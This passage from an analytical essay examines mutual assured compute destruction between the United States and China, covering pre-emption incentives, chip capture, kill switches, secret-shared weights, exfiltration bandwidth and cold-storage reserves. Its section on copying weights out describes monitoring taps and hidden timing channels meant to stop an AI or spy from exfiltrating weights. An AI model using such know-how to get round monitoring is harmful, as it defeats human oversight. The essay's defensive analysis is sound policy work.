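chance that each strikes = 2 percent ÷ (1 − k)

The chance doubles to 4 percent if k is 0.5 and rises to 20 percent if k is 0.9. As k approaches 1, the formula's result grows without limit, so even a small initial fear makes an attack almost certain.

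Warning time affects k. A state that would have two days' notice of an attack, and could retaliate afterwards, has little reason to act on a rumour. A state that would have only ten minutes' notice, and might then lose the means to respond, has to decide in advance how readily it will act on a warning. *The strategy of conflict* gives the example of a warning system that can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. For a given budget, stricter rules against one mistake allow more of the other. A state that can survive an attack and still retaliate can set strict rules against mistaking a seagull for a bomber.

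Under MACD, a state gains far less by withholding permissions first than by firing missiles first. Suppose permissions last 24 hours and China stops sending them at noon. The United States notices within an hour and stops sending its own, so Chinese chips run for about an hour longer than American ones. China gains almost nothing by going first unless it has already freed its chips from needing permission. A missile strike stops the victim's data centres within minutes, and its forces may be hit next. This is another reason to keep missiles for chips that run without permission.

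Friedman contrasts exposed data centres with nuclear forces that can survive an attack, and expects the exposure to encourage pre-emption. The contrast is only partly fair, because under nuclear deterrence each side protects its weapons while its cities remain exposed. Data centres could have the same role as those cities, but a data centre can also run an intelligence explosion, while a city is useless for attacking anyone. A government that expected to lose its data centres next week would therefore have a reason to start a breakout in them today.

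The same temptation exists without missiles. Forethought expects states to start a breakout for fear that a rival will do so first. A state would have reason to fear this even if it did not believe its rival was cheating, as long as it believed that the rival suspected it of cheating and was about to act.

Rivals can work together to reduce this danger. Schelling argued in a 1960 essay, *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), that measures against surprise attack are compatible with a national military policy, and that cooperating with potential enemies can improve a country's own position. Under MACD, the United States would benefit if China were confident that it could still retaliate after an American strike, because China would then have less reason to hurry. The two could, for example, share satellite data on forces near the data centres or give each other notice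 of exercises and planned power cuts.

Another of Schelling's essays, *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, mentions attacks that begin by accident, from a false alarm or through someone's mischief. Mischief is a particular risk when two rival countries can ruin each other and a third wants them to. A hacker who cut off the continue messages to both rivals at once could make each think the other had struck first.

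### Taking the chips instead of destroying them

A nearby rival might prefer to capture the chips than destroy them. During a fast breakout it would have too little time for that, and destroying them would be safer. But in a war that began over something else, such as Taiwan, it would have time to send troops, and every working chip it captured would add to its own compute and reduce the owner's.

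Capturing chips raises the gain from striking first. If the captured chips were worth 20 to the attacker in the payoff example, the gain would rise from 10 to 30, and striking would be worthwhile at any chance of retaliation below 43 percent, instead of below 20 percent. If locks and sabotage cut the chips' value to 5, that threshold would fall to 27 percent.

The locks that MACD requires would not achieve this by themselves, because the rival holds the permissions for the chips it might capture. In the worst case, China captures the American chips in Mongolia, the United States captures the Chinese chips in Canada, and each controls the permissions for what it has taken. The two countries would in effect have swapped AI industries. All the compute would survive, and neither country could still switch off the other's. An intelligence explosion could then follow at full speed, which is what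 MACD exists to prevent.

An owner can make its data centres less worth taking. A lock that also needs the owner's permission, which the earlier discussion of shutdown recommended, would stop the chips soon after a capture. The owner can also encrypt the models' weights and keep the key at home, so that a captor who carries off the storage gets nothing useful. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a captor who took the machines while they were running might be able to copy the weights. The owner would therefore want the machines to erase their memory as soon as they lost contact with home.

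Under Plan A, the weights would be a smaller prize than they are today, because companies would already have published most of the research behind them, and the chips would be the larger part of what an attacker could gain. Kokotajlo expects staff to destroy the chips if a takeover is imminent, but this deters an attack only if the attacker expects it too. An owner that kept its method of destruction secret might wreck its chips but fail to deter the attack. It could instead let the rival's inspectors watch a test on a few machines without showing them how the mechanism works.

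The United States had a similar problem with nuclear weapons in Europe. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases and found allied aircraft on alert with American bombs, guarded by very few Americans. They worried that an ally, or a group of its officers, could take the weapons. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a thief would need an American code to use one. Such a lock only has to delay a thief until the owner can recover or disable the weapon. A data centre is harder to recover, and a neighbouring state that held one could work on its locks for years.

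### A state that needs AI less

Mutual destruction deters both sides only if both would suffer heavily from it. In the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the essay's author imagines a China whose economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. China could trigger mutual destruction on purpose, suffer less and dominate afterwards. American officials who foresaw this would refuse to sign the agreement. China might also refuse, for fear that an unstable American president would trigger the destruction for no good reason.

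A state would do this only if it cared a great deal about its relative position. Suppose it counts each point that its rival loses as a gain of w points for itself. Deliberate destruction then pays if:

w × rival's loss > own loss

If China would lose 30 and the United States 50, w has to be above 0.6. Few governments seem to value a rival's losses that highly in peacetime, but they might in a war. The advantage could also be short-lived, because although China would be ahead in factories, the destruction would leave the United States with a much larger share of the surviving compute, which would put it ahead in AI.

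The argument is probably strongest in the early 2030s, when one economy might have adopted AI much faster than the other. Later in Plan A's scenario, AI does most of the work in both economies, so neither could easily absorb the loss of its data centres. A country with almost no AI of its own would have the strongest motive to provoke strikes. If it could trick the United States and China into destroying each other's data centres, it would gain relative power without losing anything.

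### Three or more powers

Plan A concentrates on the United States and China, but in Forethought's figures for the scenario's 2040, other countries hold 45 percent of active compute, more than either of the two. Astral Codex Ten describes these other countries as observers that barely have a vote and follow the rules in exchange for access to AI, a share of the wealth and data centres on their territory. Supposedly none of them could do much with AI alone, which is hard to accept given how much compute they hold.

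In Forethought's European example, the United States and China can each destroy only some of Europe's data centres. Suppose the split is even, Europe attempts a breakout, and the United States destroys its half while China does nothing. The AI Futures Project's fivefold rule implies that half the compute gives about 62 percent of the speed, so Europe's intelligence explosion takes only 1.6 times as long. China might hesitate because it doubts the evidence, or because Europe has promised it a share of the results.

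Placing every site within reach of every rival would, in theory, prevent one side from striking first and keeping its own compute. But few places are close to both American and Chinese forces, and the sites would be exposed to capture from several directions. Continue messages, which chips would need to keep running, are more flexible because they work at any distance. A chip in Europe could require permission from both Washington and Beijing, so either government could stop it by withholding permission.

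Letting more rivals stop the chips would also cause more interruptions. In the earlier example, an owner lost about 1 percent of its computing time to one rival's false alarms. If nine rivals could each stop the chips, it would lose almost 9 percent. The agreement could instead let chips run as long as seven of the nine sent permission. A single nervous government could not stop them then, but stopping a real breakout would take three governments, and a cheater would need to win over only seven instead of all nine.

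A third power gives the other two a reason not to strike first. If the United States and China destroyed each other's compute, Europe would be ahead. But the same risk discourages them from punishing a breakout. A third power also makes retaliation harder, because a victim whose chips suddenly stopped would have to work out which rival had done it. Two rivals acting together could share the gains unless the victim could destroy the compute of both.

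Kokotajlo expects a lot of squabbling over who may destroy what. He told 80,000 Hours that the major powers should probably be able to destroy the compute, because otherwise they would not comply, but that North Korea should not. He is not very worried about these negotiations, though he thinks they would quite plausibly fail.

### Sharing control of the data centres

Several countries could own data centres together instead of threatening each other's. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries shared communications satellites. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia,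 New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project.

The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block a major decision alone, and so could any four founders together. To pass one, the United States would need at least five other founders.

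Half the compute would be on American soil, where the United States could seize it after the project had created AGI. To guard against this, the proposal would give leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

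Forethought suggests dividing the weights using a technique called Shamir's Secret Sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member gets a different point on the line. Any two members can draw the line and read off the secret, but one member alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Requiring six members means using a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine. In practice the members would probably share a short key this way and use it to unlock the much larger file of weights.

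An American seizure would then yield half the chips and an unreadable file if the other founders' switches failed, and only the file if the switches worked. The safeguard is weaker while a model is running, because the machines have to hold the model in readable form. That would be the best time for the United States to strike, so the other founders would need switches that worked within minutes and that American engineers could not quietly disconnect.

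The proposal does not specify whether one founder could use the switches alone. If one could, each founder would have a stronger veto than the voting rules allow, since a country that lost a vote could still turn everything off. If each of the nine founders had a 2 percent chance of wrongly doing this in any year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be about 17 percent. Requiring three founders to act together would make wrongful shutdowns very rare but would give a seizing state more time.

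The United States might refuse such switches. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* mentions a milder variant from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. No founder could then make demands by threatening to destroy all the project's chips, but the threat would also be much smaller. In the proposal, the eight other founders together have 15 percent of the equity. If they owned the same share of the chips, destroying all of their chips would slow an American breakout by only about a tenth.

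China is not a founder, though it could join as an ordinary member. The project therefore guards against surprise among allies but does little about surprise between the United States and China. It might even provoke an attack, because Forethought wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance. Forethought published the proposal as work in progress, and its author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because a software-driven intelligence explosion now seems more likely to be mild.

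If the United States and China, the two main rivals, ran a facility together, neither could destroy the other's compute and keep its own, because they would have only shared machines apart from hidden chips and cold storage. Both would have staff in every control room, so a secret breakout would be very difficult. The danger would be capture, since whoever seized the facility would get all the shared machines.

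| Arrangement | What a successful surprise would gain | Who can stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| MACD | A monopoly, if the attacker protects its own chips | The rival, for each owner's chips |
| Forethought's international project | The half on American soil, but not the stored weights | Any founder or several together, depending on the rules |
| Finnveden's variant | All the chips that their owners fail to destroy in time | Each founder, for its own share |
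| US–China joint facility | All the shared compute and any running models | Either country, if both have switches |

A joint facility would give each country a complete veto, so the country better able to withstand a shutdown would have an advantage in every dispute. Staff from both countries would also learn how the best systems worked and could use that knowledge in a secret project at home. The site would be harder to choose than under MACD, because it would have to be somewhere neither army could reach first.

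## What would the seizing state still have if its data centres were destroyed?

Destroying the chips in time would stop a breakout, but the cheating state might keep much of what it had gained. Copies of the model weights and research notes can survive elsewhere. Plan A also deliberately leaves each country a stock of chips that its rival can't reach, and the cheating state could run the copied model on those while it rebuilt.

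### Copying the weights out

Plan A's defenders think the weights would be very hard to remove. According to Astral Codex Ten, the data centres' links to the outside would be so slow that copying an AI's weights over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. The post gives neither the speed of the links nor the size of the model, but the arithmetic is simple:

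copying time = size of the file ÷ speed of the link

The weights of a model with ten trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill 10 terabytes, or 80 trillion bits. Copying them would take about 22 hours at 1 gigabit a second, the speed of a good home fibre connection. For the copying to take 30 years, the link could carry no more than about 85 kilobits a second, one and a half times the speed of a 1990s telephone modem.

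| Speed of the link | 10 terabytes of weights | 100 megabytes of code and notes |
|---|---|---|
| 85 kilobits a second | 30 years | 2.6 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 2.5 years | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 22 hours | Less than a second |
| 100 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Less than a second |

The limit would have to apply only to hidden traffic, meaning data that leaves without the inspectors being able to account for it. If it applied to everything a data centre sends, 85 kilobits a second would be enough text for only about 60 customers receiving 30 words a second each. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes taps that hash the traffic on all the data wires between a cluster and the outside world. A "Secure Gateway Device" would remove signals that the hashes can't reveal, such as a message hidden in the timing of the traffic. The goal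 is to make secret exfiltration through the tapped wires infeasible.

The limit would also have to apply to the combined total from all of an owner's sites. If 100 data centres each leaked a different hundredth of the file at 85 kilobits a second, the whole model would have leaked in less than four months.

Slow links do much less to protect research. A new algorithm might fit in a few megabytes, and the people who invented it can remember how it works. Most research under Plan A would also be public. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that covert projects could use about 38 percent of all AI progress if companies published their algorithms and training code, as the plan recommends. The figure would be 24 percent if only selected auditors saw the research and passed on what mattered for safety, and 7 percent if the labs communicated almost nothing to the outside. The weights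 are better protected, with 90 percent secure even in the most open version. In a breakout, the cheater alone would therefore have the new weights and whatever it had discovered since it began cheating.

These precautions work against an AI or a spy trying to get data past the people who run the building. But an owner that decided to break out openly could expel the inspectors, disconnect the taps and use an ordinary fast link. It could also have an employee carry the weights out, since 10 terabytes fits on a single large hard drive. Getting the weights out would then take hours or minutes instead of 30 years.

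In the 3.5-day example, the owner could send the whole file three times over a 1-gigabit-per-second link. Forethought expects a cheater to keep copying throughout the breakout, so if the data centres were destroyed, the owner would lose only the progress made since it began its last complete copy. Over this link, that copy would be between 22 and 44 hours old. Losing two days of work would matter in a two-week explosion, but most of the gain would survive. A 14-hour explosion would end before the first copy was finished, so the owner would need a faster link or a hard drive.

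The rival could treat a disconnected tap or a large unexplained outflow as a violation, without waiting to learn what the chips were doing. Geography would help China a little, because any aircraft carrying hard drives out of Mongolia would have to cross Chinese or Russian airspace. Sending the data by satellite would avoid that restriction.

### What stays in cold storage

A stolen or rescued copy of the weights is useless without chips to run it on. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy of the 10-terabyte model would take at least 125 of them. Any large country could find that many after an attack. An intelligence explosion needs far more chips, to run many copies and test what they invent, and the seizing state's quickest source would be its cold storage compute.

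These reserves exist because MACD is meant to restart the old race, not end AI development. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, says on Reserve's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* that he wants a failed deal to leave the world at least as well off as if nobody had tried one.

Restoring the old amount of compute also restores the old balance. Forethought gives these shares from the scenario:

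| | Active compute in 2040 | Compute in cold storage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 percent | 80 percent |
| China | 20 percent | 8 percent |
| Other countries | 45 percent | 12 percent |

Destroying the active data centres would change the ratio of US to Chinese compute from 1.75:1 to 10:1. Other countries would go from having more compute than the United States to having about a seventh as much.

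Under the AI Futures Project's fivefold rule, American AI research would run about 1.5 times as fast as China's with 1.75 times as many chips, and five times as fast with ten times as many. Suppose the reserves together equal the world's compute in 2030, and that an intelligence explosion using all of it would have taken a year. Using only its own reserve, the United States would need 14 months and China almost six years.

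Exfiltration would shorten the cheater's time, depending on how much of the explosion it had completed before it lost its data centres:

time still needed = share of the work left × time the whole job takes on the surviving chips

In 2033, a 3.5-day response would stop a 14.6-day explosion about a quarter of the way through. The table shows what would follow if the United States were the cheater and had saved all its progress. The second row replaces the planned reserves with reserves in the same proportions as the active compute of 2040.

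| Reserves (United States/China) | United States, starting afresh | United States, with a quarter done | China, starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent/8 percent | 14 months | 11 months | 70 months |
| 35 percent/20 percent | 25 months | 19 months | 37 months |

Better software would shorten all these times but leave the comparison much the same. With the planned reserves, cheating would gain the United States three months, while China would be more than four years behind even if the United States had saved nothing. If China responded quickly, the division of the reserves would therefore hurt it far more than the exfiltration. A slow response would change that, because with 90 percent of the work done, the United States would need only about six more weeks.

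If China broke out, the United States could stop it and also regain a tenfold lead in compute, whereas China could stop an American breakout only by accepting a worse position than it had held the day before. The American threat is therefore more believable, and MACD deters China better than it deters the United States. Washington might even be too ready to act on weak evidence, and officials in Beijing would know that. China could still choose destruction if it expected a disaster otherwise, since it may be better off years behind in a slow race than hours behind in a fast one.

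Dividing the reserves more evenly would make the Chinese threat more credible. But the United States would then lose much of its old lead if the deal failed, and keeping that lead is one of its reasons to sign. Negotiators could start with the old balance and move a little towards the current one each year, although China might then want the deal to last longer than the United States did.

Forethought also has the opposite worry, that the deal would strengthen China too much. Even after the data centres were destroyed, China would keep the published algorithms and probably some of the world's best chip technology, both big advances on its position today. Forethought considers it very plausible that China, given its industrial strength, would end up dominant if the deal collapsed. The 10:1 ratio describes only the first day after the destruction. After that, the balance would depend on who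 could rebuild faster.

Countries could also store AI systems to use if their data centres were destroyed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests saving the weights of safer but less efficient models, along with huge numbers of specialised chips that can run only those models because the weights are built into the hardware. Hospitals and businesses could then keep using AI after the other chips were gone, so a government would lose less by enforcing the deal. The specialised chips could not train a new model, but if they ran an expert-level AI, it could help design one.

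### How long a strike would delay superintelligence

A researcher's 2026 model of military strikes on AI compute estimates how much time the strikes would gain. It tests the MAIM proposal of Hendrycks and colleagues, so it assumes that the strikes hit each country's home territory and that no treaty has arranged the data centres in advance.

The model first sets a target for effective compute, which combines the number of chips with the efficiency of the software. If a better algorithm halves the computing a task needs, effective compute doubles. The targets correspond to milestones such as AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers, and superintelligence. The model then works out when a country would reach each target with and without a strike:

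delay = date reached after the strike − date reached without it

Most of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project's forecast of the world's compute and its model of how more compute speeds up software progress. Data from the research group Epoch AI show how each country's chips are distributed among its data centres. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute, but its share falls to 9 percent by the time of the strike, because the model assumes tighter limits on imports, smuggling and remote access.

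| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, on data centres | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, on the supply chain | The leading chip and chip-packaging factories | Nearly ten times the peak delay, but only if the strike comes early |
| Medium | Both | About the same peak, but the strike stays effective for longer |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90 percent of the new compute each month | A much longer delay |

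The strikes delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. A strike in the last year before superintelligence delays it by at most three years.

Attacking the data centres alone achieves little because new chips arrive so quickly. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If a country whose capacity was growing at that rate lost 90 percent of its chips but still received every new chip it had planned to buy, it would recover its pre-strike total in about six and a half months. A year after the strike, it would have 73 percent of the chips it would otherwise have had, putting it a little over three months behind schedule.

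Striking the chip factories prevents this recovery. There are at most ten or so leading ones, and the model's author thinks destroying them would probably remove more than 90 percent of new compute for years. But this works best early, before most of the chips needed for superintelligence are made. By the time a government has strong evidence that a rival is close to superintelligence, the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs.

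The defender can also pool its surviving chips. In the model, a government can give nine-tenths of them to its leading AI company, which uses them only for research. This nearly cancels out the medium strike. For example, suppose the leading company had a quarter of the country's compute and used 63 percent of that for research, or about 16 percent of the country's total. If a strike destroyed 80 percent of the country's chips, nine-tenths of the remainder would be 18 percent of the original total, so the company would have slightly more research compute than before the attack. A light strike could therefore speed up the company's research.

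On a conservative estimate, the attacker would need to destroy several dozen targets, each of which might contain several buildings. The model's author considers this almost infeasible for China, because China would have more sites to hit and a military less able to reach them. China also buys many of its own AI chips from the supply chain it would be attacking.

Some of the assumptions favour the defender. One is that it keeps building at the planned pace after the attack, although the author expects that the attack would scare off investors and insurers and that a government might have to pay instead. Another is that the attacker hits only compute and its supply chain, so the defender's researchers and their knowledge survive.

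The extra year or two might also be less useful to safety researchers, because there would be less cooperation and more secrecy. A country that had just lost its data centres would probably move its AI work into fortified sites under military control and concentrate on capabilities that could defeat the next attack.

### Why a breakout under MACD would be different

Destruction should be more effective under MACD than in the model, for several reasons. The data centres are next to the rival, which can also stop their chips by withholding continue messages. Inspectors know where the chips are, and the plan puts the chip factories within the rival's reach too. After the weaker strikes in the model, the owner counts on new chips to make up its losses, but it could not do so if the factories were destroyed.

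The destruction would also be more complete than in the model's initial strikes, which destroy about 90 percent of computing capacity. Reserves of 200 million H100-equivalents, the scenario's world total for the start of 2029, would be only 0.3 percent of the 60 billion it has by 2034. By the fivefold rule, destroying 99 percent instead of 90 would make the surviving research five times slower, and destroying 99.7 percent, which would leave only those reserves, would make it more than ten times slower.

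But the owner would be much closer to superintelligence than in most of the model's scenarios. Plan A's AIs match top human experts by the mid-2030s, and a state that broke the deal could use every algorithm the deal had banned. The relevant result is therefore the one for a strike in the last year, and even a year could greatly overestimate the time left, because with 60 billion chips the whole explosion might take only days.

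The time a strike gains depends on how much work the seizing state has left. Cutting its compute from 60 billion H100-equivalents to 200 million slows research about 54 times, so a remaining week of full-speed work would take about a year, and a remaining hour would take a little over two days. The model's figure of three years for a late strike is only an upper limit, and a strike in the final hour could gain almost no time.

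If the enforcing state spared the chip factories because destroying them would wreck the economy, the time needed to replace the lost chips would depend on when the strike happened. In Plan A, compute grows about fivefold a year at first, so a country that lost nine-tenths of its chips in 2031 could replace them within about five months. After 2034, growth slows to 1.6-fold a year, and replacing the same share would take about 17 months unless the country diverted more of its industry to making chips.

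The enforcing state would also lose its own data centres, whereas an attacker in the model may keep its compute unless the victim strikes back. A delay of one to three years is less attractive if both countries restart from their reserves and one reserve is ten times as large as the other. The delay would still restore something like the old race if the response came before most of the work was done.

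### Rebuilding the data centres

New chips need buildings with power and cooling. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest frontier data centre built so far took about four months. The fastest planned build for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. Finke therefore recommends that a country leaving an AI agreement give four months' notice, so that the others can respond before a newcomer with enough chips catches up.

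The same figures suggest how quickly a cheater could use its reserves. If it kept the chips in working data centres, it could load the copied weights and resume within hours. If the chips were in crates, it would first have to build a data centre or find a surviving building with enough power. That might take four months for the first site and longer for the rest. The United States' share, 80 percent of a 200-million-chip reserve, would draw about 220 gigawatts if each H100-equivalent needed 1.4 kilowatts with cooling. Even if the chips were five times as efficient, the United States would need about 45 one-gigawatt sites.

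Keeping the reserves in crates would make exfiltration less useful, because the cheater would have to wait months for new data centres before it could do much with what it had saved. The rival would see the construction by satellite, and could negotiate, rebuild its own sites or threaten another attack. But the new data centres would probably be on the cheater's home territory, where an attack would risk the major war that MACD was meant to avoid.

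Finke's recommendation assumes that construction times stay the same. By the mid-2030s, Plan A's robots might put up a data centre in weeks. The enforcing state would then have to destroy the robots as well, or verify that they were not building anything.

Keeping reserve chips in crates would also deprive honest countries of backup computing power just when they had lost most of their supply. The agreement could let each country keep a small part of its reserve ready to run for hospitals, power grids and other essential services, and require it to store the rest without power connections. Inspectors would have to check that the stored chips stayed in their crates, even though the rival's forces could not reach them.
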